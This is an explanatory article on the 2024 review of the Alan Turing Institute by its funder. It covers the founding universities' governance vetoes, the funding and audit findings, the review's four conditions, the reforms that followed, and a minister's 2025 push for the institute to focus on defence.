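# The UKRI review of the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2024, and what became of its recommendations

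## The institute, its funder and how the review was carried out

In 2023 an independent panel reviewed the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), for its main public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In its report, published in April 2024, the panel praised the research, found that the founding universities' control was hindering the institute's national role, and advised EPSRC to continue funding the institute for another five years if it met four conditions. The press often calls this "the UKRI review", after EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation, the national public research funder. The press also uses that name for a separate, more critical midterm review that UKRI concluded in April 2026.

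### A joint venture with its funder inside it

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, proposed a national centre for data science in 2013. Ministers took up the idea the following year, and EPSRC coordinated the work of setting up the institute. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*, the government put in £42 million over five years, and the five universities chosen to lead the institute (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) were to add money of their own. The institute opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library in London. It added AI to its remit in 2017, on the recommendation of the Hall-Pesenti report on the British AI industry, but its formal charitable object still mentions only "the fields of data sciences".

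The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) lists six members: the five founding universities and EPSRC. They are bound by the articles of association and a joint venture agreement signed on 31 March 2015. Until both documents changed in February 2024, each member appointed one trustee, and the members' appointees had to be in the majority on the board at all times. This limited the number of independent trustees to five. The agreement also gave board members a veto, to which the panel would object. EPSRC was therefore in the odd position of paying the institute's grant while also being one of its members and having a seat on its board.

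Eight more universities joined later, on different terms. Newcastle University (2017) announced the first four in November 2017: Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London. Birmingham and Exeter followed in January 2018, according to the University of Birmingham's *University set to join Turing Institute* (2018). Bristol and Southampton followed in April, bringing the total to thirteen. The institute chose them for the quality and fit of their research and the new expertise they could bring. The University of Southampton's *Southampton to join The Alan Turing Institute* (2018) adds "their willingness to contribute financially" as a criterion.

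In its 2020–21 accounts, the Alan Turing Institute (2021) recorded contributions of £5 million from the founding universities and £8 million from the later partners for 2019–20, or £1 million per university in both groups. After the founders' original grants ran out and the pandemic strained university budgets, the board cut all the universities' contributions for twelve months. That year the founders paid £1.6 million in total and the later partners £4.8 million. Despite their contributions, the later partners had no right to appoint trustees. By the time of the 2024 review, the founding universities no longer contributed to the core budget.

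### Core funding, other income and the new strategy

The grant at stake in the review is what EPSRC calls core funding. It pays an institute's running costs: the executive, the personnel, legal and IT departments, the rent, and some functions closer to research, such as programme management. Outside funders seldom want to pay for these. In theory, secure core funding lets the institute attract outside money for the research itself, which funders call leverage.

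The Alan Turing Institute received £45 million in 2023–24, of which EPSRC supplied £18.7 million. Of EPSRC's money, £10 million was for core operating costs, a little over a fifth of the institute's income. Another £5 million went to AI and "digital twins" (computer models that track a real object or system) for work on climate and biodiversity. The panel put core funding at £15 million a year, equal to a third of the institute's 2023–24 income. It probably added those two sums, since it described its figure as core costs plus supplemental funding for research programmes.

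Most of the rest came from partners. Research partnerships brought in £11.4 million. A trading subsidiary, which holds the institute's commercial contract with the defence and security agencies, brought in another £10.3 million. Long-term partners included the consultancy Accenture, the drug company Roche, the air traffic control company NATS and the engineering safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation.

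After the first five-year settlement, EPSRC also switched the core grant to single-year awards. It made the £10 million award for 2023–24 in August 2023, four months into the year it covered. An institute funded this way cannot easily offer three-year posts. The review mattered because it was the route back to a longer settlement.

In March 2023, two months before the panel first met, the institute published a new strategy, *Turing 2.0*. It replaced a loose collection of research programmes with three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. The institute picked them by asking whether the problem mattered greatly to society or the economy, whether data science and AI could transform the field, and whether the UK had an advantage that would let it lead. Each challenge was to have "missions", narrower targets such as the early diagnosis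 of disease or the automated defence of critical computer networks. The strategy also set three broader goals: to advance research and apply it, to train people, and to inform public debate. It promised a new university network with little bureaucracy, open to any eligible UK university, in place of the closed group of thirteen.

The panel therefore had to judge much of the strategy as a plan. The chief executive who had launched it, Sir Adrian Smith, was leaving, and the board appointed Jean Innes to replace him in June 2023, a month after the panel began. Doug Gurr remained chair of the board.

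### How the panel worked

UKRI reviews every institute it funds. It left this one to EPSRC, whose AI and robotics team organised it. The rules of the exercise are in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the published report, which also names the panel and everyone it interviewed. ("Quinquennial" means five-yearly. The institute was in fact eight years old, and the panel mostly looked at the previous five.)

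The terms of reference were broad. They asked the panel to assess the institute's purpose and its place among other AI organisations, the quality of its science, its influence on government, its delivery against past objectives and whether its operating model was fit for purpose. They also asked for advice on the scale and form of future investment, including whether some other funding arrangement would give EPSRC better value, so the core grant itself was open to question. The panel then worked to four criteria:

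- the quality of the programme, past and planned;
- the vision and strategy for the next five years, and how well they matched UK priorities;
- leadership and management;
- added value, meaning the economic and wider benefits of having an institute at all, and its role as an advocate for the field.

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the review panel. The six other external members were Patrick Baker and Veronica Bowman of the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); Julia Black of the London School of Economics; Alistair Fitt, vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes University; Jonathan Legh-Smith of UK Quantum, an industry group; and Sarah Sharples, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport. Kedar Pandya, a senior EPSRC official, advised them. Nobody came from the five founding universities or the eight later partners,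 which was surely deliberate given what the panel would have to say about them. The panel also had no members from abroad or from companies that build AI.

The panel held its first meeting on 10 May 2023. It read documents that the institute supplied and interviewed the institute's executives, staff and partners, then a wider group of researchers, officials and business people. Two teams of UKRI auditors worked in parallel. The Risk and Assurance team examined governance, risk management and internal controls, using the institute's papers and interviews of its own. The Funding Assurance team checked whether the institute could account for its research grants as UKRI's terms required. The panel received the audit findings before it finished its review, and considered them close to its own. Neither audit team gave the institute the highest mark available.

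In September 2023, before all the interviews were finished, the panel gave draft feedback to the chief executive and the chair of trustees. A first full version followed on 31 October. All the panel members commented on it in November, Jennings signed off the main text on 19 December, and the final version is dated 20 December. Written responses from Innes and Pandya were added on 1 March 2024. They appear as forewords, and the sections near the end meant for them still read "to follow".

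UKRI published the full review in April, after the Chancellor had announced £100 million in new funding over five years. The accompanying announcement, *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, focused on the institute's value. It covered the conditions in one sentence and did not mention the founding universities, so anyone who read only the announcement would have missed the review's main criticism.

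### How independent was it?

EPSRC chose a panel of outsiders and did nearly everything else itself. Its staff served as the secretariat and kept the minutes, and the version history lists EPSRC as the authority for every draft. Pandya advised the panel, was the official to whom it addressed its advice, and wrote EPSRC's reply, which thanked the panel for "a fair and impartial report". None of this was hidden, and funders usually run the reviews they pay for, but the panel had no staff of its own and EPSRC was present when it deliberated.

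EPSRC also had ties to the institute under review. It was one of the six members whose joint venture agreement the panel would criticise. Neil Viner of EPSRC was a trustee of the institute until 31 August 2023, well into the review, and the panel interviewed Viner along with other board members. In June, seven weeks after the panel first met, UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute* (2023) said the institute's role was "to work in partnership with EPSRC" in bringing the country's AI researchers together. The panel also had a smaller conflict of interest. Two of its six external members worked for Dstl, which was a strategic partner of the institute and paid for a research centre there.

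The list of interviewees leans the same way. It has 61 names, and 35 of them carry a role at the institute.

| Interviewees | Number |
|---|---|
| Institute staff, fellows, trustees and advisory group members | 35 |
| UK academics with no institute role listed | 7 |
| Strategic partners (Accenture, NATS, Roche, GCHQ) | 5 |
| Researchers and institute heads based abroad | 5 |
| UKRI bodies, including EPSRC | 4 |
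| UK government advisers and officials | 4 |
| Microsoft | 1 |

Some of the 26 outsiders interviewed had ties to the institute or UKRI. Five worked for organisations in long-term partnerships with the institute, and four for UKRI bodies. Of the seven UK academics, only three (from Glasgow, King's College London and Queen's University Belfast) came from universities outside the thirteen. The interviewees are listed in order of appearance, and the last seventeen are all outsiders, so some of them may well have spoken after the panel had drafted its views. Four panel members had to be present for interviews with the institute's own people, but only two for interviews with anyone else.

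The panel still appears to have reached its own conclusions. It told EPSRC that its single-year grants had done harm, and it warned UKRI not to set up another institute on the same model without understanding the consequences. EPSRC published both remarks. The five interviewees from abroad included the head of the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the directors of Norwegian and Spanish AI institutes, none of whom had an obvious stake in the outcome. The audits are a weaker safeguard because both teams belonged to UKRI. However, the teams followed their own procedures, and the governance auditors also criticised EPSRC, asking it to be clearer about what it wanted the institute to report.

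Any bias in the review process probably favoured the institute. The institute supplied the list of its five most significant achievements, under the heading "Jewels in the Crown", and most of the people who described its work to the panel were doing that work or paying for it. The terms of reference allowed comparisons with similar institutes elsewhere, but the published report contains no systematic comparison, so readers cannot tell how the institute's "high-quality" research compares with that of, say, a strong university department. The criticism of the governance is more reliable because the panel could check the founders' powers in the joint venture agreement without relying on interviews.

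## What the panel found about governance, strategy, universities and money

The panel decided to judge the institute by its official title of national institute, but nobody had written down what the title required. The interviewees understood it in different ways, and the panel said that it had "not fully defined" the term either, because doing so would take a wider discussion with government and the research world. It settled for four attributes, which EPSRC published as part of the review. A national institute for AI should:

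- bring together the best people and organisations in the whole field, whether or not they are its partners;
- be independent and impartial, with a board that protects its independence;
- represent the UK abroad, to researchers and to governments;
- have a defined role towards the UK government, whether as an adviser or as a supplier of research, and keep a clear register of interests.

The panel arrived at this list during the review, so it judged the institute by a standard that nobody had given the institute in advance. The second attribute also largely decided the question of governance. The panel took an independent board to mean one with a broader membership and no vetoes, so the institute's board failed by definition.

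The institute did best on its standing abroad, where interviewees praised its profile and prestige. UK interviewees were less confident that it could represent them. Some government departments trusted its advice, and the panel called its guidance for policymakers on using AI a significant achievement. Officials elsewhere in government said the institute could not always respond as fast as they needed, even though it had placed staff inside departments. The panel declined to name it the government's official adviser on AI, a role that would need different staffing and far more money than EPSRC could supply.

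### How the vetoes worked

The panel criticised the joint venture agreement most harshly. A charity's trustees usually set its direction and leave managers to run it. The institute's agreement also involved the trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, so a single trustee could block an ordinary management decision.

The six founding members appointed most of the board. According to the institute's accounts for 2022–23 (Alan Turing Institute, 2023), they also chose the chair by unanimous decision and could dismiss the chair by a majority, and their appointees could remove the independent trustees. The board had to consult the founding members on any change to the constitution.

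Suppose the chief executive wants to close a research programme based mostly at one founding university and open its budget to researchers anywhere in the country. Ten of the eleven trustees agree. The eleventh, appointed by that university, sincerely believes the programme is the institute's best work and votes against. That one vote blocks the proposal, which an ordinary board would pass by ten votes to one. The chief executive can drop the idea or try to win the university's consent with a smaller cut or a longer run-down. Next time, the chief executive will probably consult the founders first and leave out whatever they might block, so the veto affects decisions even when nobody uses it. The veto can be removed only with the consent of those who hold it, because the agreement is a contract among the founding members.

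The trustees had already reviewed the constitution during 2022–23, before the panel first met, and proposed changes to suit the new strategy. In June 2023 they were still consulting the founding members, and the new rules took effect only in February 2024, after the panel had recommended making core funding depend on them. The panel was therefore pressing for reform that the trustees had begun but could not finish alone.

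It is unclear how much damage the vetoes did. The panel mentioned "instances" in which decisions or changes were slow and difficult but described none of them, and it said only that the arrangement "may have limited" the institute's benefits. It was firmer in saying that some outside researchers felt "disenfranchised".

The panel also found it hard to justify the founding universities' powers, which let them block the institute's decisions. It credited the universities with an "immense contribution" to the institute's early years. But they had put in their money to match the first round of public investment, and they no longer paid anything towards core costs. The accounts strengthen the panel's case, since in 2022–23 the five universities paid the institute £1.4 million, all of it restricted to research, and received £3.7 million in grants from it.

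The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft, who was involved from 2014, thinks the trouble began with the original design rather than the founders' formal powers. In *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025), he recalled that the funders had pushed competing universities together with too little money to change how they behaved, and that most of them kept some of their research areas out of the venture. He called the initial set-up "exclusive, and fragmented at same time". If he is right, removing the vetoes would speed up decisions but would not by itself make the universities cooperate.

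A writer for UnHerd (2025) argued instead that power lay largely with EPSRC, as the main funder, and that ministers had no direct power. The argument is true of the institute's survival, since EPSRC could end it by withholding the grant, but less true of daily business, where EPSRC had one of eleven board seats and no more of a veto than anyone else.

### Partner or competitor?

Many academics complained that the institute competed with universities for grants and contracts when it was supposed to help them work together. Some interviewees worried that this distorted the field. Others said that a single university could have done the institute's research, or that universities were already doing it. Researchers who wanted to work with the institute said that the paperwork was complicated and that it wasn't clear how to get involved.

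The sums help to explain the resentment. The institute received £30.8 million from the research councils in 2022–23, of which only £10.1 million was the core grant. Much of the rest came through dedicated awards rather than open competitions, but university researchers could reasonably think that some of it might have gone to them. The institute did pass on £11.2 million in grants that year. About 57% of this went to the thirteen partner universities, including the third that went to the founders. This fits the panel's remark that the institute's past engagement seemed "selective" and based on established partnerships.

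The institute can answer the complaint by showing what funders call additionality, which means doing work that one university could not do alone and an ordinary research grant could not support. The panel found several good examples. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which the institute set up in 2022, brings policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines to study security questions. A health data lab run with the Royal Statistical Society gathered experts from across the UK to answer the government's statistical questions about COVID-19. The panel also singled out the Research Engineering Group, the institute's in-house team of software engineers, as a resource that no university could match.

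Several industrial and foreign interviewees valued the institute as a "one-stop shop", where one contact could put together a project with academics from several universities. The panel applauded this, but distinguished between giving a company access to the institute's own academics and helping universities build partnerships that would continue without the institute. It also found no clear entry point for anyone not already working with the institute. The companies it heard from were mostly existing partners, which had already found a way in.

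The panel reported hearing opposite views on whether one university could have done the work and on whether the institute reached every region, and it did not choose between them. It wrote that "not all programmes" were thought to add something, but it did not name any that added nothing. Named projects therefore support the case for additionality, but the only evidence of duplication is what unnamed outsiders told the panel. The outsiders may still be right, but settling the matter would have meant asking, for each programme, who else could have run it, and the panel published no such exercise.

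### A strategy without a plan

The panel liked *Turing 2.0*. It thought concentrating on the three grand challenges would increase the institute's impact, and it had confidence in the new chief executive and the chair. The institute later admitted that its earlier work had been "more diffuse, sometimes siloed in independent programmes", so there was little dispute that it needed a tighter focus.

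The panel could not find an account of how the institute would carry out its strategy. The documents and interviews did not make clear which new programmes would start, which old ones would stop, shrink or change purpose, or what results to expect. This is a serious gap in a strategy meant to do fewer things, because the hard part is choosing what to give up. The panel found the vision clearer in its detailed interviews than in the published document, and doubted that the staff understood it as well as their leaders did. People outside the institute wondered how its work on health or the climate would fit with the plans of the other research councils and government departments that already covered those subjects.

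Some of the vagueness is excusable because the strategy was new and the chief executive had changed, but the preparation had been expensive. EPSRC had given the institute £10 million in 2021–22 to lay the foundations of *Turing 2.0*, all of which the institute had spent by March 2023, and another £5 million in 2022–23 to continue the work. EPSRC could have expected this funding to produce at least a list of what would close.

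### Where the core money went

The panel had trouble working out from the institute's documents how the institute had used its core funding, so it could not tell where the money had done the most good. The institute also gave the panel no financial plan or projections for the next five years. EPSRC's single-year grants made such planning harder but also more necessary, because other income was ending. Two large research council programmes, AI for Science and Government and Living with Machines, were due to end during 2023, and the agreements with the eight later partner universities had expired that March. Together these three sources had supplied £13.3 million in 2022–23, a quarter of the institute's income. The institute was in no immediate danger, since it held more than £50 million in cash and short-term investments, though some of that was already promised to research projects.

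The panel was not entirely clear about what the core grant was for. It accepted that the grant had to cover running costs, but then said it expected the institute to use the money primarily for research, for bringing the field together and for unexpected opportunities. Crowcroft has called the review's report "badly ambiguous", which is fair on this point.

UKRI's Funding Assurance auditors gave the institute's handling of research grants an opinion of "limited" assurance. They had three concerns:

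- **Timesheets.** Staff did not complete them consistently. When someone divides the week between projects, the timesheet is the evidence for how much of their salary each grant should pay. Without it, the auditors could not place any significant reliance on the staff costs charged for people who worked only part of their time on one UKRI project.
- **Indirect costs.** Grants contribute to overheads such as buildings and administration, and the institute had no method for calculating them. It charged a flat rate.
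- **Cash accounting.** The institute recorded its core spending when it paid the bills. Under accruals accounting, the usual method for an organisation of this size, it would have recorded each cost in the period to which it belonged, which makes one year's spending easier to compare with that year's grant.

EPSRC was more involved in these problems than the panel's criticism suggests. It shared responsibility for two of them, since it had agreed to the flat rate as an interim solution and the institute had adopted cash accounting on EPSRC's guidance. Neil Viner, the EPSRC official on the board, had chaired the institute's audit and risk committee in 2022–23.

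The auditors' published summary contains no allegation that anyone misspent money. The institute's external auditors had also approved its 2022–23 accounts without qualification, which means that the accounts gave a fair picture overall, though not necessarily that every hour of staff time was charged to the right grant. Until the institute fixed the problems, UKRI would check its final spending statements more closely before making the last payment on each grant.

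### A "good" system in need of fundamental change

The governance audit was more favourable. UKRI's Risk and Assurance team gave "moderate" assurance, meaning that some improvements were required, and described "a good governance system". It found that risk management was robust and that the board and its committees discussed risk properly, although the trustees needed to state more clearly how much risk they would accept. The auditors saw a case for appointing an internal auditor, which the institute had decided against. They also wanted the institute to seek outside strategic advice. The trustees had stood down their board of independent scientific advisers in 2021–22, intending to re-form it once the new strategy was out, so they approved the strategy without it.

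On grants, the governance auditors said that the management of large programmes appeared to follow good practice, but they had checked the paperwork only lightly and relied on what interviewees told them. The funding auditors' less favourable opinion deserves more weight because they looked at the timesheets.

The panel said the system the auditors had called "good" needed to "change fundamentally" because it was judging who held power, while the auditors were judging controls, such as whether the board discussed risks, whether its committees did their work and whether somebody checked the spending. A board can meet on time, keep excellent minutes and manage its conflicts of interest while five universities retain the right to block anything they dislike. The auditors had also noticed this and said the institute needed to negotiate with its founding members to update the constitution. But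 they treated it as one improvement among several, whereas the panel thought the institute could not be truly national without it.

The headline of Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024), published on 24 April, sharpened the panel's criticism by putting in quotation marks a phrase that the panel never used. The panel's word was "hindrance", which the article quoted correctly. The headline was still a fair inference, because the panel demanded a "fit-for-purpose" structure in future, which implies that the existing one was not. The article also wrongly reported that the panel had judged some programmes to duplicate work elsewhere, when the panel had only passed on that opinion from others.

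Times Higher Education also noted a more radical criticism from Tony Blair and William Hague, who had recommended winding down the institute's functions because they thought it had not kept the UK at the cutting edge of AI. The essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes a related complaint from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, that the government's advisory channels had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Crowcroft recalls an earlier missed chance, when Edinburgh could not build a language model because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of web text. The panel did not address this criticism. ChatGPT had been public for five months when the panel first met, but the panel's report does not mention language models.

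## The conditions and recommendations, and what was done to meet them

The panel sorted its advice into three grades. EPSRC was to release no further core funding until the institute had met the four conditions or agreed a timetable for doing so. It was not to withhold funding over the seven recommendations, but was to take progress on them into account when judging the institute's performance. The three suggested actions, the lowest grade, were for the institute to explain its new strategy better, find a wider audience for the Turing Way (its online handbook on open and ethical data science) and apply its own ethics research to its other projects.

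The institute did not have to meet every condition before the money was released. By the panel's definition, it had to resolve each one with EPSRC "or have a clear timeline for resolution and agreement". The heading of the panel's table has "and" instead of "or", but the panel presumably meant "or", since a condition already resolved would not need a timeline.

The panel set tight deadlines. It wanted a statement of strategy, an implementation plan and a financial plan by March 2024, about three months after it finished its report, although the institute had seen draft feedback the previous September. It wanted a new constitution by December 2024, "preferably before any additional core funding is awarded". By the time UKRI published the review in April, the three March deadlines had passed and the Chancellor had promised the institute £100 million in the March Budget. EPSRC awarded the money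 in May.

EPSRC's published reply, which Kedar Pandya signed on 1 March, does not make clear which conditions the institute had met by then. Pandya wrote that "a plan of action is in place", with some changes made and others "in train". That was all the panel's rule required, but an outsider cannot tell from the reply which conditions EPSRC enforced.

### 1C: a new constitution

Condition 1C required a constitution that the trustees and EPSRC both accepted, with a written assurance plan setting out each change. The constitution had to end the founding universities' control and let the institute act for the whole country. Jean Innes, the chief executive, called this condition the "most crucial", and it is the one the institute most clearly met. The members approved new articles of association and a new joint venture agreement in February 2024, ten months early, and the institute described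 them in its annual report that July.

| | Before February 2024 | After February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' seats | Each of the six members appointed one trustee | Each member can nominate candidates for one seat, but the board decides |
| Balance of the board | Members' trustees always held the majority | Independent trustees must at least equal members' trustees in number |
| Disputed decisions | Any trustee could veto | The chair, an independent, has a casting vote in a deadlock |
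| Choosing the chair | The members, unanimously | The board, by a supermajority |
| Removing the chair | The members, by a majority | The board, by a simple majority |

The vetoes have almost certainly gone, because a casting vote would be useless on a board where any one trustee could still block a decision, but the institute's annual reports do not state this outright. In June 2024 the trustees also handed all day-to-day decisions to the chief executive, who could now close a programme over one university's objection and might not need to ask the board at all.

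The five founding universities are still members, each with a claim to a seat, while the eight later partners and every other British university have none. The members also keep some decisions, such as approving the choice of external auditor. Company law normally lets members with three-quarters of the votes rewrite a company's articles, so the five could presumably still do so if they all agreed. The reform removed each founder's power to obstruct on its own, which was the panel's main complaint, but it did not make the institute answerable to anyone new.

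The board's membership changed more slowly than its rules. In February 2024 it had five trustees from the universities and four independents, including the chair. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the first university nominees to need the board's approval were Jane Hillston of Edinburgh and Anne Trefethen of Oxford, in November 2024. The independents reached parity only in June 2025, when Sally Radwan joined, so the board took sixteen months to satisfy its own rule. It did so partly because Frank Kelly, one of the universities' trustees, had retired in April and had no successor by the end of the year. EPSRC's seat had been empty since August 2023. Pandya attended as an adviser instead, which made the funder's position less awkward.

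The institute reduced its sources of scientific advice, although the governance auditors had asked for more. It stood down its Research and Innovation Advisory Committee when the joint venture agreement changed, and it did not revive its board of independent scientific advisers. By 2024–25 the only advisory group it listed was its Strategic Partners Board. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* reports that the 2026 midterm review recommended restoring external scientific advice.

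### 2C and 3C: a strategy with choices in it

Condition 2C required the institute to explain what *Turing 2.0* would involve and its expected results. The statement had to cover each grand challenge, how the older research would fit in, and what the institute would add to work done elsewhere. Condition 3C required a plan for carrying out *Turing 2.0*, with objectives, milestones, performance indicators and a list of the activities that the institute would start, stop or repurpose.

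The panel had made funding conditional on clear programmes. Pandya put the money first, replying that certainty of funding "will enable the Turing to develop and articulate focused programmes". There is a case for this, since it is hard to plan five years of research without knowing the budget. But it meant that EPSRC committed £100 million before the institute had made the choices that the panel found missing.

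In July 2024 the institute reported that it had appointed four new directors of science and innovation to lead the grand challenges and had begun implementing a transformation plan. During 2024–25 it reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. Innes wrote that the decisions followed from the board's new direction and EPSRC's conditions, and that the projects were not closed because of the quality of their work.

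The figure of 78 is less informative than it looks. A project that finished on its planned date counts the same as one that the institute cut short or one that moved to a new home, and the institute did not publish the split. Still, a body that had worked on several hundred projects in the five years before the review was now trying to concentrate on a handful of missions:

- defending critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, against cyber attacks;
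- forecasting weather, sea ice and other environmental conditions;
- cutting carbon emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure;
- building digital twins of patients' hearts;
- modelling physical systems, a piece of fundamental research that supports the rest.

The institute did not give research on AI's social effects, which the panel had praised, a mission of its own. After an outside review of that programme, the institute turned it into a "function" that would respond to requests from government and others as they arose, which lowered its standing.

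The missions meet much of 2C, about a year late. There is less evidence that the institute has met 3C. The 2024–25 annual report describes each mission's purpose and what it has produced, but gives few targets or dates. For example, the heart researchers had applied an automated method for building virtual hearts to more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health research database, but a reader cannot tell whether this was ahead of or behind plan, or when the first hospital should be using the results. EPSRC may have seen a fuller plan. The clearest public date is 2026–27, when the institute expected to be "wholly focused" on its missions, by which time two of the five years of funding would be over.

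### The effect on staff

Condition 3C required the institute to name the work it would drop, so some conflict with the people doing that work was likely. After reviewing its research, the institute turned to its operational teams. It gave some staff notice of compulsory redundancy before the end of March 2025, and it made termination payments to thirteen people that year, up from nine the year before. By mid-2025 the institute was only slightly smaller, with average staff numbers down from 438 to 433. The restructuring was still under way when the trustees signed the accounts in December 2025.

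Several of the institute's leaders also left. The chief operating officer left in July 2024 and the interim finance director in December. A new chief technology officer joined in October 2024 and had left by May 2025. Innes, who described the year as "both a significant and challenging period", resigned in August 2025. Research Live linked the resignation to "reports of staff unrest" and to the technology secretary's concerns about strategy.

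The institute had anticipated some of this. In 2024 it listed losing staff and researchers during the transition among its main risks, and its remedies were regular communication, staff surveys and directing people to support services. These might have helped people cope with the changes, but they gave staff no say in which projects continued.

### 4C: a financial plan

The panel wanted a five-year forecast of all income and spending, including the outside money the institute expected to attract, with regular reports to EPSRC comparing the results with the forecast. EPSRC was to set out any limits on how the institute could use the core grant. The institute also had to fix everything the funding auditors had criticised and report in enough detail for others to track the core grant.

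The five-year award made the forecast easier, since it fixed the institute's largest source of income in advance. The institute told its trustees that restructuring would return it to surplus. It ran deficits of £8.8 million in 2023–24 and £9.2 million in 2024–25, and its cash and short-term investments fell from £50.5 million to £28.4 million over the two years. Most of this was deliberate, because the institute was spending grants it had received earlier and paying for new projects while the old ones were still running. It could not do this for long, since by March 2025 it had £11.1 million in reserves that it was free to spend, and its own policy set a minimum of £9.2 million.

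Outside income grew more slowly than the core grant. If the £5 million environment award counts as core funding, as the panel seems to have counted it, the institute had about £1.95 of other income for every pound of core funding in 2023–24, and £1.75 a year later. Only defence income grew strongly, so the institute was becoming more dependent on defence before any minister told it to. Income at the trading subsidiary that runs the defence and security programme rose from £10.3 million to £14.4 million, while income from research partners fell from £11.4 million to £9.5 million.

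The auditors' worries about grant claims proved justified. The institute found it had overclaimed £837,579 from EPSRC in 2023–24, about 4.5% of what EPSRC gave it that year. It corrected its accounts and repaid the money in September 2025. The accounts do not include an explanation of the error. It is not evidence of dishonesty, but poor records of staff time and overheads make such errors more likely. A new finance and planning system, which had cost £3.4 million by then, went live in April 2025. Such systems usually record staff time and share out overheads, so it may have dealt with two of the auditors' three concerns, a year after the deadline.

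Outsiders still cannot see how the core grant is spent. The 2024–25 accounts combine it with other income in a general fund of £20.9 million and do not show which costs it paid for.

### What EPSRC had to do

Recommendation 1R was for the funder, EPSRC, which acted on it faster than the institute acted on most of the others. The panel had found that single-year grants were "detrimental". An institute that knows its income only until next March cannot start a three-year programme without risking two years of unfunded costs. The institute made the same complaint and described the new settlement as its first multi-year investment since 2015.

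The panel asked for at least five years of funding at no less than £15 million a year, or £75 million in total. EPSRC awarded £100 million, starting at £18 million in 2024–25 and rising by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028–29. This averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. The immediate increase was smaller, from £15 million in 2023–24, including the environment award, to £18 million the following year. The new grant also has to cover the rent at the British Library. EPSRC required a review halfway through the five years, which became the 2026 midterm review.

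In the same recommendation, the panel warned against reusing the institute's founding "model, processes, and governance". It did not say which parts of the model had failed. Judging by its other findings, it probably meant giving universities lasting control in return for a temporary contribution.

### The other recommendations

Recommendation 3R was the most ambitious. EPSRC, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the institute were to jointly define what a national institute for AI should do. EPSRC and the institute were also to agree when the institute could bid for other UKRI grants, which would have addressed the universities' complaint that the institute competed with them. The deadline was March 2024. Replying that month, Pandya mentioned only continuing to "build consensus" on the institute's role, and neither of the institute's next two annual reports sets out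 any rules on bidding.

The complaint became much weaker anyway. The money the institute received from the research councils on top of its core grant fell from about £20.7 million in 2022–23 to £4.9 million in 2024–25, mainly because large programmes had ended and EPSRC had moved more of its support into the core grant. The institute also spread its own grants more widely. Over the same two years, the five founding universities' share of the money it passed on fell from a third to a quarter, and the share going to all thirteen partners fell from 57% to about half. Its new university network had 65 members by October 2023, before the panel had finished its report. These shifts are modest but in the direction the panel wanted.

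The institute was to produce a people plan by March 2024 (5R). The plan had to cover career paths, the balance between permanent employees and visiting academics, and how much freedom the heads of the grand challenges would have from the chief executive and chief scientist. Judging by its staff figures, the institute seems to have been making choices of this kind. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25 the average number of people in science and innovation rose from 117 to 144, while the average number supporting them fell from 205 to 175. However, the annual reports do not mention a people plan, and the rapid turnover of executives suggests that any plan was not settled.

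Recommendation 7R concerned quality control. The panel worried that people would trust advice or software because it carried the Turing name, even if nobody at the institute had checked it. It wanted published code to come with a technology readiness level, a standard rating of how close something is to practical use, and papers to make clear whether the institute endorsed them. By 2024 the institute had an organisation-wide research ethics process. This is useful for deciding whether researchers should do a piece of work, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting software is reliable.

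On diversity (6R), the panel had praised the institute's efforts but saw less diversity among its senior staff and programme leaders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report* (2025) lists a Diverse Leaders project, an action plan on the gender pay gap and Turing Advance, a programme to help staff from underrepresented groups to progress. In late 2025, half of the executive team were women, including the departing chief executive. But the chief scientist and the five directors who ran the research were all men, and the panel had specifically asked for improvement in programme leadership. The institute had planned to replace its three-year diversity strategy during 2024–25, but at the end of 2025 it still listed the update as work to be done.

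## How ministers and later reviews judged the reforms, 2025–26

In May 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "an independent organisation" and was handling the realignment of its research internally, according to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*. But less than two months later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, to say what the research should be about.

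### A minister asks for defence first

Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. Sovereign capabilities are technologies that the country can develop and run without relying on foreign suppliers. He also wanted an executive team with a background in the field. Work on other subjects "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

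Kyle could not order the institute to do any of this, so his letter used funding as leverage. He wrote that the institute should keep the funding it needed to deliver *Turing 2.0*. The government would also hold its defence and security research funding at the current level for three years, place more of its own specialists in the institute and supply new research problems. But ministers might review the longer-term funding arrangement as early as 2026. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter.

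The requests were hard to reconcile. Kyle was offering to pay for *Turing 2.0*, a strategy with three grand challenges, while asking the institute to put one of them above the other two. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports that Kyle also expected the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government funding from 2026–27. Yet the government is the main customer for defence research, so an institute that specialised in it would probably need more public money, unless Kyle meant only that contracts from defence departments should replace grants from the research budget.

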